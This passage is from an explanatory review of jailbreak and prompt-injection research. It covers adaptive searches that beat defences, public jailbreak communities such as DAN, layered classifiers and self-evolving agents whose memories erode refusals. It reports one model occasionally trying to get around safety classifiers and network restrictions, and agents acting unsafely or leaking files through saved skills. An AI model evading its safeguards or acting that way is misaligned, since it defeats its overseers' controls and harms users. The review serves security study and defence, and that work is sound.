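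One of the two written defences tells the agent which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In the paper's most quoted comparison, static attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded at least 95% of the time. The 1% comes only from Spotlighting on a Llama model with MetaSecAlign, a special training against prompt injection, and the search reached 99% on the same pairing. On Gemini, the static attack succeeded in more than a fifth of scenarios. MetaSecAlign is itself one of the 12 defences. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for attackers, and the search reached 96%.

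GPT-5 Mini resisted the search much better than the other models. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate against it from 75% to 47%, so a written defence can substantially help a model that is already fairly resistant. Nasr and colleagues expect that a search with a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

The search also succeeded more often when the attacking model had a description of the defence. MELON, one such defence, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model had no information about how MELON worked, and in 95% when it had a full description.

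The direct evidence on jailbreaks comes from the reinforcement-learning attacker. It succeeded on HarmBench requests 98% of the time against RPO, an optimised system prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. Its progress against another defence, Data Sentinel, resembled the plateaus in the five-change example. Scores stayed uniformly low until the attacker found a few candidates that partly worked, then rose quickly as it refined them. Scores climbed steadily against other defences.

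### How much the search owed to selection

The gap between the static and search columns overstates how much evolution contributed. The static attack is a single text, while the search had up to 800 tries and used a capable language model to write the candidates. Nasr and colleagues compare their search with that text and with human attackers, but not with an equal number of independent attempts.

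The query counts suggest that selection often had little time to work. When Gemini had no defence or a written one, successful searches took a median of 13 or 14 queries. With eight candidates per round, half of these searches ended by the second round. Searches against GPT-5 Mini took a median of 38 to 110 queries, or roughly five to fourteen rounds, so inheritance could have mattered more there. These medians exclude failed searches. After trying a simpler evolutionary algorithm with a single pool of candidates, the researchers also doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much.

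The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios attempted by both the participants and the search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded on every scenario. For most scenarios, this compares one run of the search with several hundred people. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. These results suggest that the search was about as good as a strong individual, and that repeated runs might have closed some of the gap between it and the participants as a group.

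### Why fixed test sets mislead

A fixed test set contains attacks that worked on an earlier system. Developers often use the same attacks, or similar ones, to train or adjust a defence, so a low attack success rate may show only that the defence blocks familiar attacks. Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those. Rainbow Teaming's retrained model, for example, resisted the old prompts much better than it resisted prompts from a new search.

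A fixed set can also fail to distinguish between defences. The static attack scored 0% on GPT-5 Mini in every row of the table, including the one with no defence, while the search's success rate ranged from 47% to 81%. Anyone relying on the static result would have concluded that the model needed no defence or that every defence was perfect.

Static tests are still informative because many attackers only reuse attacks they find. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against such unsophisticated attacks. But two of the four filters, including PIGuard, which resisted attacks best, roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. A stricter filter can therefore look more secure partly because the agent does less.

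Nasr and colleagues left out one kind of defence because their attack would almost always have failed against it. In "plan-then-execute" designs, the agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so the text can't add new ones, however well a search has optimised it. Such an agent can't handle tasks where the next step depends on what it reads, but the limit this design puts on search doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

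### The time an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined.

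AISI looked for universal jailbreaks on requests related to biological weapons in two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

Two systems are too few to show a trend, and the two tests involved different work. The expert used an already public weakness against the first system but had to invent a new attack for the second. The 40-fold figure therefore reflects both a stronger defence and the lack of a public weakness to use. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's results, Davies (2025) calls attack time "a pretty rough metric".

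The improvement was also confined to certain systems and subjects. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, jailbreaking took from about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes the gains mainly to deliberate spending on defences. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. Davies says attackers' methods have improved along with the defences, and he expects that to continue.

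### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best documented of these investments. They are external filters, made from fine-tuned language models, that read users' prompts and the main model's answers and can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, uses a language model to generate examples of both, and trains the filters on those examples.

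Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make a guarded prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give, although some people did extract harmful information. The prototype achieved this partly by refusing far too many harmless requests.

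Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the work, reports a test of a revised, more practical version using 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the filters. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. Because the set of prompts was fixed, the 4.4% rate is weak evidence of how well the filters would stop an attacker who adapts.

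In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's filters held for five days. Four people then got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which is the kind of feedback a search needs. This made the demonstration easier than a real attack in one important respect, because someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the answers in a laboratory.

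*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions of the filters. Further testing had shown that separate filters for the question and the answer could miss a harmful exchange if each looked harmless alone, so a single filter now reads both together. To save money, a cheap first stage screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger filter. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity.

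The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Version | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
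| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final version were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage one, 198,000 attempts would uncover 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. At the first version's rate, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but people pursue one idea for hours, which weakens the evidence further. The rounds of testing also used different main models and some different questions and payments.

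The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final version's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the earlier paper. The drop is about 32% when compared with the separate filters in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues had rebuilt and tuned for their own tests.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. The two-stage version had also survived its bounty programme, but outside experts using automated tools and considerable effort found universal jailbreaks for it. Paid volunteers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore not reliable evidence that a specialist with a search program would fail too.

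Cunningham and colleagues also report newer evidence on the jailbreak tax. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but only 32% and 49% under two of the attacks that were hard for the first filters to block. The gap between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

### Success by number of attempts

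Most published figures on repeated attempts against current models are for prompt injection. They are still relevant to jailbreak search because they show how quickly risk grows when an attacker can keep trying.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures would be 38% within ten and over 99% within 100. The lower measured rate at 100 attempts suggests that, as in Best-of-N sampling, some cases are much harder than others.

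The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

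By mid-2026 the best models had improved considerably. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts, and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (The Decoder) adds the figure for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
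| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a slightly higher rate than 15 attempts achieved against Opus 5. Testing only single attempts would have understated Sol's vulnerability to repeated ones. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in a separate set of 129 browser scenarios.

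The newest figures come from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The tracker's results also show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

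These numbers depend on how strong the attacks are and on whether anyone adapted them to the model, so a better search could exceed them. In a separate Gray Swan competition, which Dziemian (2026) describes, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and broke every model at least once. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, describes an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally good, the chance of success per attempt would probably be below 0.05%. But that bound covers only further attempts of the same quality, and Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

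Companies' results are hard to compare because they report different things. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published success rates for different numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for its main prompt-injection test. Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### Whether a search is still practical

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can fail, deliberately disregarding the resources an attack needs. They argue that a defence should not count as secure if a day of computing on ordinary hardware can break it. By that standard, none of the 12 defences they attacked is secure, and AISI's record suggests the same about whole systems. But it matters a great deal to a provider whether an attack takes 14 queries or 200,000.

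The difference between those figures partly reflects different goals. A prompt injection has to succeed once, on one task, while a universal jailbreak has to produce detailed answers to many questions. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked were also small text classifiers, whereas Anthropic's are language models that can follow a whole exchange. The search against the small filters received their confidence scores as feedback. A provider can keep those scores private, which would leave an attacker with much less informative feedback.

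Providers can also act on failed attempts, which most red-teaming tests don't allow. Anthropic left its filters unchanged throughout the public demonstration, but says that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and patch any weakness it found. If a provider closed each account after 100 blocked attempts, finding one high-risk vulnerability in the final version of the filters would use up about 2,000 accounts at the rate in the table. The searches that beat Gemini after 14 queries would need only one account.

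Companies describe this kind of layering as their strategy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists training, isolated environments, blocking and monitoring. Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls, bounties and rapid response alongside its filters. Anthropic also says that monitoring, which can catch models as well as users, caught occasional attempts by Claude Opus 5 to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions while working inside the company.

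There is some independent evidence that the cost of an attack now differs greatly between providers. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave this help for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. Sol's resistance here contrasts with its 20% failure rate on prompt injection, so a model can be well defended against one kind of attack and poorly against another.

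These results support the more optimistic reading, but only for the most heavily defended subjects on a few closed systems. One person searching for jailbreaks on those subjects through an ordinary account would probably run out of time or accounts. A well-funded group could spread its queries over many accounts, or develop attacks on another model and try only the finished ones on the defended system. AutoDAN's prompts transferred unevenly between models, which suggests that many attacks developed this way would fail. The evidence on account bans is much thinner than the evidence on filters, and the case for bans rests mainly on arithmetic and on companies' descriptions of what they do.

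AISI makes the more modest claim that strong safeguards delay access to dangerous abilities. If those abilities stay hard to reach on the leading systems for a year or two, governments and companies can prepare before cheaper models acquire them. This delay depends on the provider running the model. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the provider has no account to close, the attacker can switch off any filter, and the developer can't patch a weakness after release. AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals, so attackers don't need to search for jailbreak prompts.

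## Jailbreak prompts copied and altered by users

People were evolving jailbreaks by hand before anyone automated the search. Users posted prompts that got past ChatGPT's refusals, and others copied them, changed them and posted the results. Users chose which prompts to pass on, and OpenAI could make a prompt stop working for everyone at once.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this activity from December 2022 to December 2023. They gathered 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified jailbreaks largely by users' own labels, such as a "jailbreak" tag, and checked the Reddit and Discord prompts by hand. This gave them 1,405 jailbreak prompts, at least 1,400 of them from the forums, servers and websites. Three people who independently labelled a sample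 of 400 prompts agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. The prompts targeted models that have long since been superseded, mainly GPT-3.5.

Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks (79%) did so only once. But 28 accounts continued sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

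### Families and their lifetimes

Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by wording. For each pair, they calculated a similarity score from the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. They linked any two prompts with a score above 0.5, which kept about 0.46% of all possible links, and used a standard algorithm to find 131 densely linked groups. They call these groups "communities", though each consists of similar texts, not people.

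About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days from first to last sighting, while the large families appeared in seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The oldest large family contains the original "DAN" prompt, which has ChatGPT play a character without rules. It first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, reached other forums and Discord about a month later, and disappeared from the collection after October.

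Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread and attract variants while the others soon vanish. The lifetimes of prompt families are weak evidence for this, because a family with more prompts has more chances of a late sighting. If sightings fell at random over a year, a family of two would span about 122 days on average and a family of nine about 292, even if their prompts worked equally well. The recorded lifetimes of some large families are also cut short, because their last sightings came in December 2023, when the collection ended. A heavily rewritten descendant would also count as a new family, making the old one look extinct.

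Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and tried them on 390 questions that OpenAI's rules disallowed, five times each. They counted an attempt as successful if the reply answered the question. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, these prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for 129 prompts from smaller families. The gap was wider among the most effective prompts, with 27% of the prompts from large families succeeding more than 95% of the time, against 12% of the others. So popular prompts tended to be more effective, but many obscure ones worked just as well.

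Both averages look high partly because the model answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. For example, it answered nearly all of the questions about political lobbying but only 5% of those about illegal activity. The tested prompts from large families raised the rate for illegal activity to 52%.

### Longer prompts and new places to share them

The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt. The average grew over the year, with peaks in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updates to ChatGPT. Prompts in the DAN family averaged 426 tokens, while those in a later family that combined role play with several other techniques averaged 934.

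Across the 55 prompts from large families, length correlated only weakly with success (0.156), and that correlation could easily be chance. This gives little support to the idea that OpenAI's patches selected for longer prompts. Length might have mattered more against later versions of the model, which this comparison doesn't test.

Copying by itself would probably favour shorter texts. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014) treated status messages that Facebook users copied from one another as an evolving population, and found weak selection for shorter variants, which take less effort to read and copy. It could also estimate which phrases helped a message spread, by comparing how often users copied variants with and without them. The same comparison isn't possible with Shen and colleagues' collection, because a prompt that thousands of people used can appear in it just once.

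A change in what people were posting could also explain the longer prompts. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of new jailbreaks each month. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, and the largest of these was FlowGPT. The two newest large families appeared only on FlowGPT, and their prompts averaged 588 and 1,050 tokens.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, later relabelled 2,674 entries marked as jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' dataset. They confirmed only about 900 as general-purpose jailbreaks, meaning prompts that a user can combine with any harmful request. They discarded 1,036 entries, all from FlowGPT and mostly long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content. If such stories became more common during the year, the average prompt length would have risen even without anyone changing a prompt in response to a patch.

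### What a model update did

Shen and colleagues also ran the prompts on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. The figures are shares of attempts that succeeded.

| Version | No jailbreak | Large families: average | Large families: best prompt | Small families: average | Small families: best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
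| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

By November, the model was much less likely to answer a question with a typical jailbreak added than the same question on its own. It even refused to say what 1 + 1 is when the question came with one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak prompts. The refusal to answer 1 + 1 is good evidence for this, since a model that had only become more careful about harmful requests would have answered.

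The November version also reversed the ranking of large and small families. If OpenAI had built its safeguard from the jailbreaks it saw most often, being common would have made a prompt less likely to succeed, which biologists call negative frequency-dependent selection. Some users seem to have anticipated this. Users of one family had explicitly asked others not to post its prompts publicly, and the family took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Three prompts from small families, two of them from Discord, still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November. Averages are a fairer comparison than the best prompts, because the best of 129 prompts will tend to beat the best of 55 by chance.

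Small changes in wording weakened the new safeguard. When Shen and colleagues introduced random typos, the success rate of the best prompt from the large families rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The average rose from 10.3% to 38.8% at most, still slightly below the rate with no jailbreak, so the typos often did little more than reverse the drop in success caused by using a blocked prompt. Copying errors alone could therefore have revived a few blocked prompts. It is unknown whether users found those variants, because the collection ended within weeks of the November release.

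Adding OpenAI's own filter, which checks the reply, to the March version lowered the average success rate by only 9 percentage points but cut the best prompt's success rate by 43 points.

The effect of the June update is less clear. Shen and colleagues found almost no change, but far fewer of Yu and colleagues' hand-written templates worked after it. The two teams used different questions and judges, and nobody has reconciled their results. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) gives some support to Yu and colleagues' result. In the large set of real chatbot conversations it examines, the model's replies became somewhat less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way.

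### Later studies

Creo and colleagues analysed a sample from more than two million conversations and found no sign that users' jailbreak attempts were becoming more sophisticated. The attempts were about as complex as ordinary conversations on measures such as vocabulary and predictability, and users' messages hardly changed over time. They conclude that human ingenuity sets a practical limit on jailbreaks, which seems too strong. They counted a jailbreak as successful whenever a classifier rated both the user's text and the reply as toxic, which would include an exchange of insults but could miss a polite request for dangerous instructions. Their result is also compatible with the longer prompts Shen and colleagues found, because most people in a general chat log aren't pasting in the latest jailbreak from a forum.

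Piet and colleagues measured change in jailbreaks by its effect on a classifier. They trained the classifier on jailbreaks from the first month of a ten-month period in 2023 and tested it on the rest. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. When they retrained it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, it caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. They attribute this to slow change in the jailbreaks people share.

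Some of that slowness comes from how Piet and colleagues built the dataset. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 texts on one website, JailbreakChat. They had no record of actual use, so they simulated it by assuming that half the users choose prompts by total votes and half by how fast the votes are rising. The same detector did far worse on prompts from automated searches. It caught only 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that had produced harmful replies, even though AutoDAN starts from a jailbreak that people wrote. A defence that keeps up with prompts altered by users may therefore miss many of those generated by a program.

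More recent shared prompts seem to work less often. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025 and tried 71 altered versions of each on nine commercial models. It reports success in 2.0% of tests, but its breakdown by risk level gives 11% and 17%, which can't average to 2%. The study is also a snapshot, so it can't show how long any prompt kept working.

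A prompt can stop working even if nobody has tried to block it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts across many models and found that only 4.7% worked at least 90% of the time on every model. Prompts that were reliable on one model carried over less often to models built on a different base model. When a provider replaces the model behind its chatbot, some shared jailbreaks will probably fail just because the model is different. The November 2023 result is unusual because it includes a test, the refused sum, that points to deliberate blocking.

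None of these studies measures how long a working prompt now lasts before a provider blocks it. The most quoted lifetime, more than 240 days for one of the five prompts that succeeded over 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, is how long the prompt had been online, and a prompt can stay online without working. When *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested prompt injections, they took effect in 4.2% of trials on small models and 0.6% on closed ones. Public attacks can also keep working after experts know about them, as Davies found with the system his team broke in 10 minutes. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) states the usual view, that individual jailbreaks fade as companies update their models while the underlying weakness remains, but doesn't measure how fast they fade. Measuring that would require providers' logs showing when a prompt first and last worked. Piet and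 colleagues say that privacy restrictions kept them from accessing user traffic.

### Missing failures and human invention

These collections record what no laboratory search can, such as a prompt's route from Discord to a public website or its disappearance months later. But they mostly contain prompts that someone thought worth sharing. Suppose users make 100 altered versions of a popular jailbreak, ten of them work, and users post only those ten. A researcher who collects the posted versions will see only alterations that kept the prompt working, even though 90 of the 100 broke it. This survivorship bias also affects GPTFuzzer's human-written starting templates.

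The bias is probably not that extreme in Shen and colleagues' data. Commenters often argued about whether a posted prompt worked, so people evidently shared some that didn't. But nobody knows how many attempts people made for each prompt they posted, so the success of shared jailbreaks can't be compared with that of unselected ones. Organizers of a competition such as the one Nasr and colleagues ran can record failures, although the participants work on set tasks for prizes.

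Human invention is even harder to separate from selection. A user who works out why a prompt failed and writes a better one has improved it without selection among variants, and in Price's equation that improvement belongs in the transmission term. The similarity scores show that two prompts are related, but not which came first or whether the second user altered the earlier prompt at random or with a theory in mind.

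Jailbreaks for open-weight models could serve as a rough control group, since a downloaded model doesn't change when its developer issues an update. If those jailbreaks lengthened and died out at the same pace as the ones for ChatGPT, OpenAI's patches would be an unlikely cause of either change. The 2023 data are too lopsided for this comparison. On FlowGPT, which requires users to name the model a prompt is for, almost 93% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

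## Experiments with agents that change themselves

A jailbreak search directly rewards prompts that the model fails to refuse. The self-evolving agents in the following experiments keep whatever helps them with their tasks, and many become less safe even though nobody selects them for being unsafe.

Most of these experiments show accumulation rather than selection. In accumulation, one agent adds to its memory, skills or tools as it works, and the additions influence what it does next. Selection requires competing variants of the agent, its prompt or its workflow. An accumulation experiment can show what a certain kind of text does to a model, but not whether agents carrying that text would replace agents without it.

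Some memory systems fall in between. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that save their "successful" attempts and later retrieve the ones that resemble the current task. Scores therefore determine which memories are kept, although the agent doesn't compete with other agents. Unless the agent also rewrites its saved memories, this process is closer to the culling Godfrey-Smith described than to full evolution.

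### Four things an agent can change

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the arrangement of model calls an agent uses for a task). One of their main safety tests was RedCode-Gen, which tests whether a model will write harmful code when prompted.

| What changed | What the agent was improving at | Selection or accumulation | Result |
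|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tasks it set itself, including coding and computer use | Further training of a single model | Safety fell in every model trained on its own data |
| Memory | Fixing software bugs | Accumulation | Refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | Routine tasks such as unpacking files | Accumulation | 65.5% of later tasks handled unsafely, with no earlier figure |
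| Workflow | Short programming problems | Selection among workflows | Refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

In the experiments on weights, a system called Absolute-Zero had one model alternately set and solve coding problems. The model's safety on HarmBench declined gradually over 200 training steps. Shao and colleagues report such declines even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Some of the starting models had not had safety training, so their decline isn't clearly a loss of trained refusal.

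SEAgent, which operates a computer, is a better example. At first it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. After training on tasks built around its own failures, it carried out the instructions and stopped avoiding the sites.

In the tool experiments, Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair led the agent to create a tool, and the second gave it a chance to reuse that tool where a security flaw would matter. The models handled the second task unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases. These experiments don't measure erosion, because a model that writes insecure code will do so whether or not it saves the result, and Shao and colleagues didn't compare the results with those of agents that wrote a new tool each time.

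In another test, agents decided whether to adopt public code in which the researchers had hidden malicious parts. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. One written safeguard, an instruction to check the code's safety before adopting it, raised that model's refusal rate to 69%.

### How memory weakens refusal

The fall from 99.4% to 54.4% comes from SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and distilled strategies from its past attempts. Shao and colleagues then put those strategies in the model's context and gave it the harmful requests from RedCode-Gen. The model's weights never changed, so the new text was bypassing the trained refusal rather than removing it.

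The success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, much less than refusals fell. Another 25% of requests got neither a refusal nor a successful harmful answer. Judged by refusals alone, the safeguard failed on almost half the requests, but fewer than half of those failures produced the harmful answer requested.

Shao and colleagues partly restored the agent's refusals with a short instruction to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and successful requests fell to 13.1%. The researchers didn't test whether an equal amount of unrelated text would also have reduced refusals, which matters because long inputs can affect a model's behaviour whatever they contain.

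Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran that kind of control. Their agents also had fixed weights and gained experience only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. At each step, the agent retrieved the three most relevant items from its memory. The researchers then gave it harmful tasks and measured the attack success rate, here the share on which it acted unsafely.

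The rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks when the agent had a fixed memory that it had built up beforehand. The increases were 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, which tests web agents, 3 to 12 points on SafeAgentBench, which uses household tasks, and 2 to 7 points on the web tasks in Agent-SafetyBench. Some of these increases are small enough to be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all 21 differences would be in the same direction by chance.

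Zhao and colleagues ran a control that removed the experience and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. They ran it on five models, with agents that kept adding to their memory as they worked. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | BrowserART: no experience | With experience | Longer instructions | SafeAgentBench: no experience | With experience | Longer instructions |
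|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Length therefore explains little of the rise. The control is imperfect, though, because the added text differed from the experience in kind as well as content, and extra system instructions might make a model more careful. Records of unrelated actions, in the same position as the experience, would have been a closer match.

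Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to a bias towards action. The stored experience describes how to complete tasks but never when to decline them, so it makes the agent more likely to act. They read cases where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and most fitted this explanation. For example, steps for lighting something are harmless in one household task but dangerous in another. Retrieving more items per step also made GPT-4o less safe, even though each item was harmless.

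On SafeAgentBench, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the experience showed the agent how to format its output. The agent had previously been harmless in these cases only because it couldn't carry out the task. Experience gave it an ability rather than removing a safeguard, so the attack success rate overstates how much its willingness changed.

When agents added to their memory continuously, the attack success rate rose early and stayed high. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

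Agents in real use would also meet harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the experience. When the memory recorded only how the agent had carried out these tasks, GPT-4o's attack success rate kept rising. When the memory included refusals, the rate rose much less, even if the memory also contained records of harmful tasks carried out, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues show both effects only in charts. The effects resemble the general shift towards refusal that Gupta and Tanwisuth found with system prompts.

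### Memories of what earned a good rating

An agent can also set aside a safety rule when its memory links another action to better results. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a questionable action had coincided with good feedback. They then gave seven leading models a new request along with each history. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, chose the questionable action in more than 60% of cases, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the histories, no model chose it.

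Because the researchers wrote the histories, this experiment measures how models respond to a misleading memory, not how often agents acquire one. A longer simulation shows one way an agent could acquire one. A customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B behaved safely on ten test requests until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began offering refunds much more freely. This change took only one rewarded incident, whereas self-training had reduced safety gradually.

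*SEABench* (2026) looks for similar cases by building situations in which satisfying users leads an agent towards later safety failures. Across three base models, self-evolving agents failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 failures (24%) for agents that hadn't evolved. The comparison supports the claim that self-evolution caused more failures in those situations. As *SEABench* notes, the situations may not be representative, so the eight-point gap is not an estimate of how much self-evolution would raise the failure rate in ordinary use.

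### Unsafe steps saved as skills

A skill is a procedure that an agent writes down for reuse. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a skill learned from a harmful task can cause harm in a later, innocent task. In its example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a new project, and the agent includes the one that leaks the files.

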